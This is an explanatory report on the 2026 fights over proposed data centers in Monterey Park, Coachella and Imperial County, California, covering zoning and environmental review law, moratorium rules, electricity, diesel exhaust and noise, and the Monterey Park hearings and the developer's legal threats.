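# Data center disputes in Monterey Park, Coachella and Imperial County, California, in 2026

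## What a data center needs and how California cities decide on one

A data center is a building used mainly to house computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. In 2026 residents of three Southern California communities fought plans for large ones. In Monterey Park, a city just east of Los Angeles, HMC StratCap, a subsidiary of the Australian asset manager HMC Capital, proposed a data center the size of four football fields close to homes. The company withdrew its application in a letter dated March 31, according to Christopher's Los Angeles Times story *'You're a liar.'*, and on June 2 voters passed Measure NDC, which bans data centers throughout the city. In the desert city of Coachella, Stronghold Power Systems planned six buildings on 240 acres, according to PS Tribune (2026). The city council ended its agreement with Stronghold in June and banned large data centers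 in August, according to KVCR's *Coachella becomes second California city to ban data centers* (2026). Only the project in Imperial County, on the Mexican border, is still active. Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing (IVCM) wants to build a complex of nearly a million square feet there, which would be the state's largest. County supervisors cleared the way for it in April, but in September a judge overturned the approval and ordered an environmental review, according to Suzuki's *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (2026). The court also struck down the county's temporary halt on data centers. The county was working on a new one as of September 22, according to Dodd's *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (2026).

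### Servers, cooling and power

Servers are computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. A large data center holds many thousands of them in racks, and nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, so the building needs cooling equipment. Some cooling systems continuously evaporate fresh water. Closed-loop systems recirculate the same liquid, which saves water on the site but often takes more electricity.

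The electricity usually arrives through a substation, which lowers the high voltage of a transmission line to a level the building can use. Even a brief outage would stop the servers, so operators install batteries to supply power for a short time until generators take over. Imperial County's filing with the state on the IVCM project, *Lot Merger #00191 and vacation of Leimgruber Road* (2026), lists a substation, a battery storage system and natural gas backup generators on a site of about 75 acres. In August 2026, the City of Rochester, New Hampshire, drafted a legal definition of a data center that included its cooling, backup power, energy storage and utility systems. That broad definition makes sense in a land-use dispute, because neighbors' complaints about noise and exhaust mostly concern the fans and generators.

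Data centers predate the AI boom, and many still only store data such as email and bank records. AI has increased the amount of computing that companies want in one place. Developers train a large model by running thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months, and answering users' questions afterward takes more computation. Those chips draw far more power than ordinary servers. The real estate firm JLL projected that technology companies, led by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, would spend $710 billion on data centers in 2026, Christopher reported. Another real estate firm, CBRE, counted a record 7,481 megawatts under construction in the main North American markets in the first half of 2026, and customers had already leased about 80% of it, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*.

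A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use equal to one million watts. The industry measures data centers in megawatts more often than in square feet because the power supply limits how much computing a site can do. Energy use is the rate multiplied by time, so a 50 MW site at full load uses 50 × 24 = 1,200 megawatt-hours a day. PS Tribune put the Coachella project at 270 to 300 MW, or up to 7,200 megawatt-hours a day. In a court brief, *Petitioners Joint Opposition to Real Parties' First and Amended Objections*, the parties suing over the Imperial County project put it at 330 MW, or up to 7,920 megawatt-hours a day. These daily figures are maximums because a data center does not run at full load around the clock.

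Fifty megawatts is also a regulatory threshold in California. Darren Eades, a broker at JLL, told Christopher that construction above that size requires extra paperwork and a longer wait for approval, under a rule known as the small power plant exemption. The largest new data centers need about 20 times that much power.

### Zoning, permits and environmental review

California leaves most land-use decisions to its cities and, outside city limits, to its counties. Each adopts a general plan, which sets its basic land-use policy, and a zoning ordinance, which must agree with the plan and lists what owners may build in each zone. When someone proposes to rezone a parcel, the planning commission reviews the proposal, and the elected council or board of supervisors votes on it after a public hearing. The City of Imperial (2025), whose government is separate from Imperial County's, described this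 procedure in a letter opposing the IVCM project. A permanent ban on data centers usually amends the zoning ordinance, and either the council or, as in Monterey Park, the voters can adopt it.

Once the zoning is in place, the kind of permit a project needs determines how much say officials have over it. Officials must grant a ministerial approval if the application meets fixed standards. A clerk checking a plan against the building code, for example, cannot refuse it because the neighbors object. A discretionary approval calls for judgment, and officials may refuse it or attach conditions. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), which requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, covers only discretionary approvals. A developer whose permits are all ministerial can therefore build without an environmental study or a vote.

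Developers and their opponents therefore argue over which label applies. In June 2025 a developer wrote to the City of Imperial that its data center was permitted as of right and exempt from CEQA. According to the city's *Data Center Project Timeline*, the city demanded an environmental study and discretionary review in July. On August 20 it added that the zoning code would need an amendment, and the developer withdrew the application the next day. Imperial County's planners, by contrast, interpreted the county's rules as giving it discretion over only one step of the IVCM project, a lot merger (the legal joining of several parcels into one), which the supervisors approved 4–1, according to KPBS's *Imperial County supervisors clear path for massive data center complex* (2026).

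An agency cannot make a permit ministerial just by calling it that. In 2020 the California Supreme Court ruled, in *Protecting Our Water v. County of Stanislaus*, that the county could not treat all its water well permits as ministerial, because its ordinance left officials to judge whether a well was far enough from sources of contamination. The court did not rule that every such permit was discretionary. Whether a permit is ministerial depends on what the rules let officials decide in the particular case, which leaves room for litigation. Dodd (2026) reported in *Judge rules data center project must undergo full environmental review* that the judge in Imperial County rejected the ministerial label for the data center's permits.

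If CEQA applies, the depth of the study still varies. The lightest treatment is an exemption, which frees the agency from studying the project further. The legislature has exempted some projects by statute, and the CEQA Guidelines, the regulations that put the act into practice, exempt other classes of projects that ordinarily do little harm. Imperial County's staff proposed an exemption for the lot merger in December 2025, calling it a minor alteration in land-use limitations, according to the planning commission's minutes, Imperial County (2025). The City of Imperial answered that the Guidelines require an agency to consider all the components of a project together, a rule that keeps agencies from avoiding a study by dividing a project into parts too small to need one. The city also argued that a million-square-foot data center is not a minor alteration.

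If no exemption applies, the agency prepares an initial study, a preliminary review of the project's likely effects. If it concludes that the project will have no significant effect once the developer takes certain measures, it can adopt a mitigated negative declaration, a fairly short document that states the conclusion and lists the measures. For a data center, the measures might be a sound wall or limits on the hours for testing generators.

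A project that may have significant environmental effects needs a full study, called an environmental impact report (EIR). The agency must prepare one if substantial evidence supports a fair argument that the project could cause significant harm, even when other evidence points the other way. The EIR has to examine alternatives to the project, and the agency has to respond to public comments before certifying it. A council may still approve a project with serious predicted harms if it requires the feasible mitigation and explains in writing why the benefits outweigh the remaining harms. The process gives opponents time, information and a written record they can use in court.

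### The urgency moratorium

Rewriting a zoning ordinance takes months, and a developer can apply for permits in the meantime. Section 65858 of California's Government Code lets a city council or county board adopt an interim ordinance, commonly called a moratorium, that prohibits uses that may conflict with a zoning or planning change under study. The council or board can act immediately, without the procedures that zoning normally requires, subject to several conditions in the text reproduced by FindLaw.

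Four-fifths of the body must vote for the moratorium, so on a five-member council two members can block it. The ordinance must also include findings that there is a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and that approving more permits would result in that threat. The moratorium lapses after 45 days. After public notice and a hearing, the body may extend it by 10 months and 15 days, for a total of one year, and then by one more year. If the body gives notice and holds a hearing before it first adopts the moratorium, it may instead use a single extension of 22 months and 15 days. Either way the limit is two years, and every extension needs the same four-fifths vote and findings. Ten days before each expiry, the body must issue a written report on what it has done about the problem.

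Coachella's council adopted a 45-day moratorium in June 2026 and in July voted unanimously for the shorter extension of 10 months and 15 days, through June 4, 2027, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Coachella council unanimously extends data center ban into 2027* (2026). City staff cited power and water use, noise and air quality. Council members wanted time to finish a permanent ban, and they finished it less than two months into the extension.

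A moratorium is most vulnerable in court over the required finding of a current and immediate threat. The California Attorney General (2023) warned in a letter on urgency ordinances that an ordinance is invalid as a matter of law if the council fails to make this finding. The letter relied on a 2019 appellate decision about the city of Huntington Park, which had frozen new charter schools after receiving what it called numerous inquiries and requests to open them. According to Justia's summary of *California Charter Schools Assn. v. City of Huntington Park*, the moratorium was struck down because interest from applicants did not amount to such a threat. By the same logic, a county that wants to freeze data centers has to show what harm the next approval would do, and wanting time to study them is not enough. Imperial County lost on this point in September.

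The statute also allows the body to adopt a new moratorium after one ends only in response to an event or set of circumstances different from the one that led to the first. It does not specify how this limit applies when a court has struck down the first moratorium, which leaves uncertainty for a county drafting a replacement.

### Opposition across the country

The most widely quoted figures on the scale of local resistance to data centers come from Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks it. Its figure of $98 billion in projects blocked or delayed is often misdated. Christopher assigned it to the second half of 2025, but Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* gives it for 20 projects between late March and June of that year. The firm's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* counts at least $156 billion for all of 2025, though it also gives a figure of $152 billion. The pace picked up sharply in the first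 three months of 2026, for which the firm's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Fortune (2026) reported from the same research that the number of active opposition groups had grown from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

These totals combine projects that were delayed a few months with projects that were canceled, and they rely on the values that developers announce. Measured in megawatts, the effect is much smaller. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, local bans were holding up 2.3 gigawatts (2,300 MW), against 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. The two counts measure different things, since a lawsuit or a hostile hearing can stall a project where no ban exists. Many bans also cover places that no developer has approached. Boise, Idaho, for example, adopted a moratorium in November 2026 with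 no large data center application pending (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

Polls give clearer evidence of public opposition. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area and 48% were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant there. In a follow-up survey in April, half the opponents cited the use of resources such as water and energy as a reason, while 55% of supporters cited jobs. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* found 61% opposed in June and July, up from 49% in February and March. The 61% is probably lower than Gallup's figure because Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter did. The 12-point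 rise between Annenberg's surveys is better evidence of a change than any comparison with Gallup's.

The industry defends data centers largely on economic grounds. According to CalMatters, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, credits the facilities with more than 665,000 California jobs in 2024 and $14.1 billion in tax revenue for the state and its local governments. The coalition's Khara Boender told CalMatters that a ban like Monterey Park's signals "that the area is closed for business."

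Local governments have still kept adopting moratoriums. By early October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). On July 14, New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centers, for up to a year, S&P Global reported. Voters had decided 47 local measures on data centers in 2026 by November 4, and 46 of the results favored tighter control, according to a count by the election reference site Ballotpedia, cited by Greenwood. In California, the advocacy group Food & Water Watch, which wants a national moratorium, counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums and bans passed or proposed between June and late October. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that count alongside seven new state laws on data centers,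 which many local officials evidently thought too weak. Oakland and San Francisco adopted moratoriums that October.

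## The data center proposed for Saturn Street in Monterey Park

### How the city made room for data centers

In 2023, before most residents had heard of a plan to build a data center in Monterey Park, the city council adopted the Marketplace Specific Plan, which expressly allowed data centers as a main use in one district. Timothy Hou, the city's director of community development, described this history at an April 2026 hearing (*MPK City Council Meeting*, 2026). HMC StratCap's site is in a different district, a business park called Saturn Park. The zoning there already permitted a "data processing facility," and Hou said such a facility could get a ministerial permit.

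In 2024 the council amended the Saturn Park rules to treat a data center as a separate use. The City of Monterey Park (2024) announced a November 6 hearing on the amendment. Under the new rules a data center needs a development agreement, a contract in which the city fixes the rules for a project and the developer usually offers something in return. The council adopts such an agreement by ordinance, so the approval is discretionary. The amendment gave data centers a defined route to approval in Saturn Park, but it also weakened any argument that HMC StratCap could build without discretionary approval. The city attorney, Karl Berger, relied on this in the City of Monterey Park's *Response to Your February 4, 2026 Letter Regarding Agenda Item 9.A* (2026), telling the company's lawyer that the project required both a development agreement and a zone change, and that courts were unlikely to interfere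 with the council's decision on either.

The project was well advanced when the rules changed. StratCap's architects had issued a site plan for a permit application in December 2023, and the city signed its environmental study on October 31, 2024, six days before the hearing on the new rules. HMC Capital bought the property from EQ Office for $39 million in December 2024, according to Bisnow's *Monterey Park Votes To Explore A Permanent Data Center Ban*. At that point it had a favorable study but no right to build. Much of the site's appeal came from the Mesa substation, which is five minutes away and whose capacity Southern California Edison (SCE), the local electric utility, had roughly doubled within the past few years.

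The City of Monterey Park's study, *1977 Saturn Data Center Project Public Review Draft Initial Study/Mitigated Negative Declaration* (2024), found that the project needed mitigation in only four areas: cultural resources, tribal cultural resources, geology and soils, and hazardous materials. It required none for air quality, energy or noise, which became three of the residents' main complaints. The public could comment from October 31 to December 2, 2024. The city posted the study on its website and notified the county clerk and other public agencies, but many neighbors did not hear about the project for another year. Steven Kung, who lives about 1,300 feet from the site, told LAist that he learned of it when his husband showed him a social media post.

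The City of Monterey Park (2025) scheduled the council's hearing on the project for November 19, 2025. According to Berger's letter, the developer asked for a postponement on November 14 and again on December 3. Oladimeji (2025) reports in *250,000 Feet Data Center Proposal in Monterey Park, California Faces opposition* that the council was due to decide on December 3 but delayed the matter until January 21 because of public hostility. The two explanations are compatible, since growing opposition gave the developer good reason to want more time. According to the city's announcement, *Public Hearing Continued for Proposed Data Center Project in Monterey Park* (2025), the developer asked the council on December 19 to table the project with no new date. It also promised community meetings and agreed to prepare a full environmental impact report.

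### The building and its neighbors

The site covers 15.8 acres at 1977 Saturn Street, about seven and a half miles east of downtown Los Angeles. A two-story office building from 1979 stands on it. A bank used the building as offices and a data center until 2016, when the complex had only one diesel backup generator.

The nearest homes are apartments about 65 feet northwest of the site's boundary. La Loma Park, a plant nursery and a reservoir's water tanks lie to the north, with houses beyond the park and to the west. The site plan puts the outdoor equipment yard, which would hold the generators, about 183 feet from the nearest land zoned for housing.

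The Initial Study describes a one-story building of 218,400 square feet. The notice for the November 2025 hearing gives 247,480 square feet, 13% more, but still cites the 2024 study as the project's environmental review. News reports generally used the larger figure.

Private clients would have rented space for their servers in seven data halls. The site plan shows 3,584 cabinets at 10 kilowatts each, or about 36 MW for the computers. Cooling and other equipment would have brought the maximum demand to 49.9 MW, just under the state's 50 MW threshold. The developer would have built, owned and operated a 24,000-square-foot substation in the northeastern part of the site. SCE would have connected it to the Mesa and Newmark substations with a 66-kilovolt line on seven or eight new steel poles.

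The design uses 23 air-cooled chillers on the roof, connected to a closed loop. The planners expected this cooling system to consume essentially no water once in operation, but Granda (2026) reported in *Monterey Park neighbors push back on proposed data center* that the facility could use more than 15,000 gallons a day to cool its servers. The study's emissions model assumed a higher total of 12 million gallons a year, or about 33,000 gallons a day, for all indoor and outdoor uses. If the closed loop works as described, nearly all of that water would have to go to uses other than cooling, which is hard to explain for a building with up to 26 workers and landscaping that needs little water.

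Reports also differ on the number of diesel generators. Oladimeji gave 14. Je-Show Yang, in a guest opinion for the local news site Colorado Boulevard, gave 24, as did Streetsblog LA's *Monterey Park to Draft Ballot Measure Banning Data Centers* (2026). The Initial Study for the design that the city studied lists 14 generators of 4 MW each, and the site plan shows all of them. Twelve would run in an outage and two are spares. The planners considered 12 enough for the full load of 49.9 MW, although 12 would supply only 48 MW.

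The figure of 24 may come from a later revision. Global Energy Monitor's *1977 Saturn Data Center Project power station*, an entry in a database of power plants, lists 96 MW of diesel generation at the site, which is exactly the output of 24 generators of 4 MW each. The entry cites council papers from December 2025, by which time the planned building had also grown. If the developer did add ten generators, the city's study covered only 14 of the final 24.

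### How much electricity it would use

Running at 50 MW all year, the data center would use 438 million kilowatt-hours of electricity (50,000 kW × 8,760 hours). Shaolei Ren, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of California, Riverside, compared the load to that of 40,000 homes, Streetsblog LA reported. That works out to 10,950 kilowatt-hours a year per home, which is close to the national average. California homes use considerably less, so the same electricity would supply more than 40,000 of them.

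The total of 438,000 megawatt-hours is an upper limit, because the city's planners assumed full load in every hour of the year. But they also expected the building to have an average power usage effectiveness of 1.2, meaning it would draw 1.2 watts for every watt that reaches the computers. With all 36 MW of computers at full load, the building would draw an average of 43.2 MW, or about 378,000 megawatt-hours a year. It would use less if clients left some of their servers idle.

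Opponents also compared the project's electricity demand with the city's. Yang put it at 1.7 times the city's residential use, so the data center and homes together would use 2.7 times as much as homes do now. This comparison leaves out shops, offices, schools and hospitals, so it doesn't show how much the whole city's use would rise.

County figures allow a rough check. According to the Initial Study, the data center at full load would use the equivalent of 0.64% of the 68,485 gigawatt-hours (millions of kilowatt-hours) that Los Angeles County uses in a year. Monterey Park had about 61,000 of the county's 10 million residents in the 2020 census, or 0.61%. If the city uses electricity at the county's average rate per resident, it uses about 418 gigawatt-hours a year, and the data center would roughly double that. Monterey Park is largely residential, so it probably uses less than this, and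 its consumption would somewhat more than double. But the site alone is very unlikely to use three times as much as the city, because the whole city would then have to use only 146 gigawatt-hours a year, about a third of the county's average per resident.

### Electricity bills

Residents feared they would have to pay for the equipment the data center needed. Kung told Granda that SCE would build a substation for the project and pass the cost on to residents. HMC StratCap said in a statement that there would be "no pass-through costs or increases to electricity rates for Monterey Park residents," because the company would pay for a dedicated distribution system.

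The company has the better argument about the substation, which it would own, but its promise about rates is much weaker. Ren pointed out to Granda that upgrading transmission lines and adding generation is very expensive and could raise rates. A utility spreads the cost of shared equipment over all its customers, and state regulators approve SCE's rates for its whole territory. So a developer in one city can pay for its own connection, but it cannot guarantee its neighbors' rates.

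The data center could also reduce what other customers pay. A large customer that runs day and night helps pay for existing lines and substations. If it pays more than it costs to serve, other customers' share of the fixed costs falls. The net effect depends on how much new equipment the utility has to build and how regulators divide the cost.

The Saturn Street data center alone would probably not have changed household bills noticeably. SCE told the city that it had enough capacity to serve the project. At full load the data center would use 0.4% of the 110,690 gigawatt-hours that state forecasters expected in SCE's territory in 2026. (The planners gave this share as 0.64%, which is the share of the county's consumption.) The comparison with growth is more useful, because growth in demand forces a utility to build. A 2018 state forecast had demand in SCE's territory rising by about 8,000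 gigawatt-hours between 2024 and 2030, and the data center could account for more than 5% of that increase. Ren's warning is more persuasive when applied to many such projects together, whose combined effect the city could not assess by studying a single building.

### Diesel exhaust

The generators were the most serious health concern. Meredith Stevenson of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, told Granda that they emit fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which cause asthma, lung cancer and heart problems. HMC StratCap replied that its generators were among the most environmentally advanced emergency models available, that hospitals rely on such machines, and that the South Coast Air Quality Management District strictly controls their use.

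The district generally limits a new emergency diesel engine to 50 hours a year of testing and maintenance. It also caps the added cancer risk from new equipment at one in a million for the most exposed person, or ten in a million if the equipment has the best available controls for toxic pollutants. The generators would need the district's permits before operating.

The weakness of the city's study is that it left the generators' exhaust out of its estimate of the data center's daily pollution. The city estimated that operations would emit 0.25 pounds of nitrogen oxides a day, against a threshold of 55 pounds. That figure covers vehicles, landscaping equipment, paints and consumer products. The planners called the loss of grid power hypothetical and left emissions from generator testing to the air district's permits.

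But in the energy chapter, the planners assumed that all 14 generators might run for up to 50 hours a year for testing, and estimated that they would burn about 199,000 gallons of diesel. The study's pollution estimate omitted the generators' exhaust but counted exhaust from vehicles that would burn about 1,000 gallons a year.

Its treatment of cancer risk has the same gap. For the two years of construction, the planners calculated an added risk of 2.49 in a million at the most exposed home, well below the threshold of ten in a million. They did not calculate the risk from the generators, which would remain for the life of the data center, because the developer would have to submit that calculation with its permit application.

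The council would have voted on the project without knowing how much the generators would emit 183 feet from the nearest residential land. That was a better argument for a full environmental impact report than the general dangers of diesel. The exhaust would not necessarily have harmed anyone. The air district might well have required cleaner engines or shorter tests, and generators that run a few dozen hours a year pollute far less than their size suggests. HMC StratCap agreed to the full report in December 2025, then withdrew its application about three months later.

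In August 2026 the California Energy Commission (2026) began a full environmental impact report for a larger set of generators at a data center in Vernon, also in Los Angeles County. The set consists of 40 diesel generators with up to 99 MW of backup power.

Another concern is the combined pollution from backup generators at many data centers. In a letter opposing the environmental report for a project in Placer County, in Northern California, the Center for Biological Diversity (2026) wrote that more than one gigawatt of diesel backup had been approved for California data centers since 2017, and argued that pollution from such generators can travel hundreds of miles. That figure is the generators' combined capacity, but most of them rarely run. Their combined exhaust would matter most in a regional blackout, when many data centers would start their generators at once.

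### Noise

Residents worried about two kinds of noise. Jesse Damon told Granda that noise from the project could disturb sleep and harm mental health, a concern mainly about machines that run all night. Robert Castro, a retired ironworker who lives within a mile of the site, was worried about generator tests. He told the council in February 2026 that the noise would be like having an airport blocks away, Streetsblog LA reported. Mark Rudholm, a resident who has worked in data centers, told the same meeting that they are quiet. Both men could be right, because a data center may be quiet on most days and loud during a generator test.

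To reduce noise, the developer planned to surround the rooftop equipment with 16-foot acoustic screens and put the generators in sound-reducing enclosures behind a perforated wall about 20 feet high. The city concluded that the noise would not be significant, relying on its *Noise and Vibration Analysis Memorandum*, which consultants wrote for the developer.

The chillers are the harder problem because they run at night, when the neighborhood is quietest. Decibels follow a logarithmic scale, so 23 identical chillers at the same distance are 10 × log₁₀(23), or about 14 decibels, louder than one. An increase of 10 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud to most people. In open air, each doubling of the distance from a small source reduces the noise by about 6 decibels, and a screen that blocks the line of sight reduces it further. A noise forecast for a bedroom near the site therefore depends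 heavily on the chillers' rated noise and on how well the screens work, and only measurements at a finished building could have confirmed it.

The generators' effect on neighbors depends as much on the testing schedule as on how loud they are. If the operator tested the 14 generators one at a time and used the full 50 hours a year allowed for each, neighbors could hear a generator for 700 hours a year, or almost two hours a day on average. Testing them all together would cut that to 50 hours a year but make each test much louder and concentrate the exhaust. The city could have negotiated limits on the hours and frequency of tests in the development agreement.

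## The Monterey Park hearings of January to March 2026 and the developer's withdrawal

### The residents' campaign

Hrag Balian and Emily Chu, a married couple with backgrounds in technology, first heard of the proposed Saturn Street data center in November 2025, when someone asked about it in their group chat for tracking immigration enforcement in the San Gabriel Valley, the region east of Los Angeles that includes Monterey Park. No one in the chat knew about the proposal. According to Resilience's *The ripple effects of organizing against data centers* (2026), the couple read more than a thousand pages of documents on the project, some obtained through public records requests. They also went to a public hearing on it and found the council chamber empty.

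The organizers calculated from the documents that the data center would triple the city's electricity use, and they put this claim in their petition, Action Network's *No Data Centers in Monterey Park*. County averages suggest that use would somewhat more than double. The organizers also wrote that the servers would train AI, among other uses, but this was a guess, because private clients would have rented the space and decided what to run there.

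Balian and Chu took their findings to San Gabriel Valley (SGV) Progressive Action, a racial justice group with roots in the Black Lives Matter movement, and with its backing they started No Data Center Monterey Park. The campaign began with five residents, according to Wang's *Rage against the machine* (2026). Andrew Yip, an organizer with SGV Progressive Action, credited the group's "existing network of volunteers" for the quick start in an interview for L.A. TACO's *How to Stop A Data Center in Your Backyard* (2026). The campaign had to move quickly because the council was due to decide on the project on December 3. By that evening, more than 200 people had emailed comments against the project, and the crowd filled the chamber and stood in the hallways, People's Tribune reported. Bryan Marsh, an HMC StratCap executive, told the meeting that the company wanted to engage with the public as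 much as possible.

The campaign held dozens of teach-ins in December and January, one of which drew about 200 people. Organizers explained the risks they saw in data centers, showed newcomers how to comment at a council meeting, and asked what else the half-empty business park could become. More than half of the city's residents are immigrants. Organizers put up yard signs, went door to door speaking Spanish and Chinese, and published the petition in both languages and English. To draw people to City Hall, they set up a mahjong parlor and put on a traditional Chinese lion dance, Christopher reported in the Los Angeles Times.

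Some organizers believed that the company chose Monterey Park because of who lives there. "They see a small city full of Asians and Latinos," Steven Kung said in LAist's *How Monterey Park residents pushed back on a data center*, adding that the developer did not expect them to fight back. Balian made the same charge. Neither offered evidence of the company's motives, and the nearby substation and zoning that already accommodated data centers are a simpler explanation for the choice of site.

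Residents' distrust of City Hall had a firmer basis and predated the project. Paul Isozaki told the council in February that neighbors had also learned late about a transplant center once planned for the same property, and had to organize against it. Isozaki also complained that the city had spent more than $20 million reinforcing a hillside on land worth less than half that. These remarks are from a machine-made transcript, City Council Transcripts' *City Council Meeting Feb 4 2026* (2026).

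### January 21: a 45-day moratorium

The council held its first meeting on a moratorium on January 21, 2026, the third anniversary of the mass shooting in Monterey Park. Members began with a moment of silence and approved the design of a permanent memorial, according to City Council Transcripts' *City Council Meeting Jan 21 2026* (2026). Then they turned to data centers. Hundreds of people had come, many of them from a rally outside, and the city opened the lobby for the overflow.

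Nearly 80 residents spoke over about five hours. Much of their anger was about secrecy. "I have dinner with you guys," Katherine Torres, president of the Monterey Park Women's Club, told the council members. "Why didn't I know?" Alex Leon, a mathematician, said the city should be built "for people, not machines." Others feared that one approval would lead to more, since the developer owned a second parcel on the street.

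Laziza Lambert, speaking for HMC StratCap, told the audience that the company wanted to be a good long-term partner, and some people jeered. In a handout, the company promised strictly regulated generators, efficient water use and noise similar to that of an ordinary commercial area. It also offered a public park, more than 200 construction jobs and more than $5 million a year in tax revenue, or about $80 for each resident. Only a handful of speakers supported the project.

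The council then went further than the agenda required. Jose Sanchez already opposed data centers, but Mayor Elizabeth Yang had not publicly taken a side. Yang said that her mother and stepfather lived within a mile of the site and added, "I'm not going to vote for something that's going to hurt my own family." She also faulted the developer for doing too little to inform people. The audience stood and applauded. The developer's lawyer soon cited Yang's and Sanchez's statements as evidence of bias.

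All five council members voted for the 45-day moratorium that Vinh Ngo had requested, which barred the city from accepting or processing data center applications until March 7. At first this changed little for HMC StratCap, which had asked the council in December to set its project aside. The instruction for staff to draft a permanent ban during those 45 days was more serious for the company.

### February 4: the unions and the ballot proposal

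Two weeks later Ngo proposed a ballot measure that would ban data centers throughout the city and allow housing in Saturn Park. The clerk again received close to 80 requests to speak. Yang asked people not to repeat one another, because about 20 had gone home in January without getting a turn. She also asked the audience not to shout, because the noise would keep the software from translating the meeting for people who did not speak English.

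This time many union members came to support the project. Richard Wong, a union worker and 46-year resident of neighboring San Gabriel, said that jobs in the building trades had let him support a family, according to Rampage's *Monterey Park residents weigh in on AI Data Center*. He wanted skilled local workers to build the data center. Some residents answered that construction jobs are temporary, which is a weak objection to make to construction workers because they make their careers out of temporary jobs. A stronger objection is that the company expected only 26 permanent jobs.

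David Hanson, who represented the plumbing trades, based his argument mainly on the state's environmental review process. He said that nobody wanted the city "turned into a science experiment" and that the process exists to analyze and resolve worries about noise and air quality before anyone builds. Other tradespeople urged the council to drop the ballot measure and go ahead with a full environmental impact report.

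The supporters' best argument was that a ban would stop the study before anyone could learn whether cleaner generators or better sound screens would solve the problems. Residents themselves had demanded a full report in December, and HMC StratCap had agreed to prepare one. Opponents could reply that a favorable report would have made the project easier to approve, and that the council could have approved it even after an unfavorable one. Many opponents also objected to having a data center in that location at all, and measurements of noise or exhaust can't settle that land-use question.

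Some supporters came from outside the unions. Mark Rudholm, the resident who had worked in data centers, called them "quiet, secure, low impact neighbors" and said they were not dangerous factories. A speaker who gave her name as Amy Smith said the city could write strict rules that would become a model for others. She also compared the opponents to people stomping their feet and covering their ears. Paul Lang, a resident, objected to being called childish for not wanting polluted air. Streetsblog LA reported that tradespeople felt disrespected by the booing, while residents thought the unions had packed the chamber for the developer.

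Many people on both sides disliked the idea of a ballot measure, for different reasons. The unions wanted the council to judge the project after a study. Carrie, a resident of the city's fifth district, wanted a ban but thought an election was risky because the developer could outspend its opponents. Others disliked combining the measure with housing. In an email included in the City of Monterey Park's *Agenda Item No 9A Written Communications* (2026), Bill Torbey asked the council to leave the future of Saturn Park to a separate public process.

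Sanchez agreed that the wording should come from the community and that housing could go into its own measure. Henry Lo said cities needed the state to set rules, and backed a bill by state senator Sasha Renée Pérez on data centers' diesel generators and electricity costs. Just after midnight the council voted unanimously to have staff draft a measure, giving them a month to return with options. The vote did not ban anything or put a question on the ballot.

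### The threat to sue

James Pugh, a lawyer at Sheppard Mullin who represented HMC StratCap, had threatened litigation in an email to the council members at 3:34 p.m. on the day of that vote, before they voted. He had also sent them an email headed "Litigation Risk Letter" on December 2, the day before the packed December meeting.

Pugh mainly argued that the council had prejudged the project. On November 19, 2025, he wrote, city staff issued a report finding that it would cause no significant environmental harm. An independent consultant had worked on the study behind that finding, and the city had drafted an ordinance for approving the project without further review. Then in early December the council reversed itself under public pressure, with no new evidence. Pugh cited members' remarks to the press and what he called their coordination with opponents as showing "an unacceptable probability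 of bias." At the podium that night, he acknowledged that the city had discretion but said its members must remain neutral, and he accused some of actual bias. Streetsblog LA took him to mean Sanchez and Yang.

He also laid the ground for three constitutional claims:

- A citywide ban, or even a long moratorium without evidence behind it, could amount to a taking, meaning that the government deprives an owner of property without paying for it.
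- The reversal violated due process because it was arbitrary and because the company had not received a fair hearing.
- The council had violated equal protection by singling out one company out of ill will. The ban would apply to everyone on paper, but HMC StratCap had the only data center proposal in the city.

City attorney Karl Berger replied the same day in a letter that the city published with Pugh's. He objected that Pugh had waited until the afternoon of the meeting to write, although the agenda had been public since the week before. The project was not on that agenda, he wrote, and the company had caused much of the delay it complained of by asking for the postponements. He added that the company had promised to inform residents and hold community meetings, and then "did nothing."

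Berger argued that the council was setting citywide policy for a type of land use, which the law allows regardless of any pending applications. He added that the approvals the company needed were also legislative decisions. He warned that the city would try to recover its legal costs if the company sued for damages, and he accused Pugh of trying to deter officials from exercising their constitutional rights. He wrote that the project would get a fair hearing if it came back.

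The bias dispute depended on what kind of decision the council was making. Council members act somewhat like judges when they apply existing rules to one applicant, and have to keep an open mind, but when they write new rules they act as legislators and may campaign on the issue and announce their votes in advance. Pugh argued that the project involved both kinds of decision. Yang's remark about her family would have been awkward for the city at a hearing on the project itself, but it mattered much less for a citywide ban, and even less if voters adopted the ban.

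The city had changed direction, as Pugh said, but the staff's favorable finding was only advice, and the council had never approved the project. The study behind the finding had also left the generators' exhaust out of its pollution estimate. The takings claim faced a further difficulty because an owner usually has to show a severe loss in a property's value, and HMC StratCap would still have had a large site in a business park with other possible uses. A month later, Marsh asked the city to help find other uses for the site.

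Lambert had promised a community meeting within a couple of weeks of the January hearing, but the company scheduled its meetings for February 28, four days before the council's next vote on data centers. The City of Monterey Park (2026) announced on February 25 that it had only just learned of the meetings and had no part in them, and that the company had not notified the council or staff.

### March 4: Marsh faces the crowd

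The crowd booed Marsh at the March 4 hearing. Christopher's account, the best known, appeared in early April and does not give the hearing's date, so it is easy to misdate the hearing to April. But Christopher quotes Marsh as saying "Our preferred path is not to litigate," and CALÓ News quotes the same words in its report on the March 4 meeting. Christopher also writes that the council sent the ban to the June ballot at the end of the hearing, which it did on March 4.

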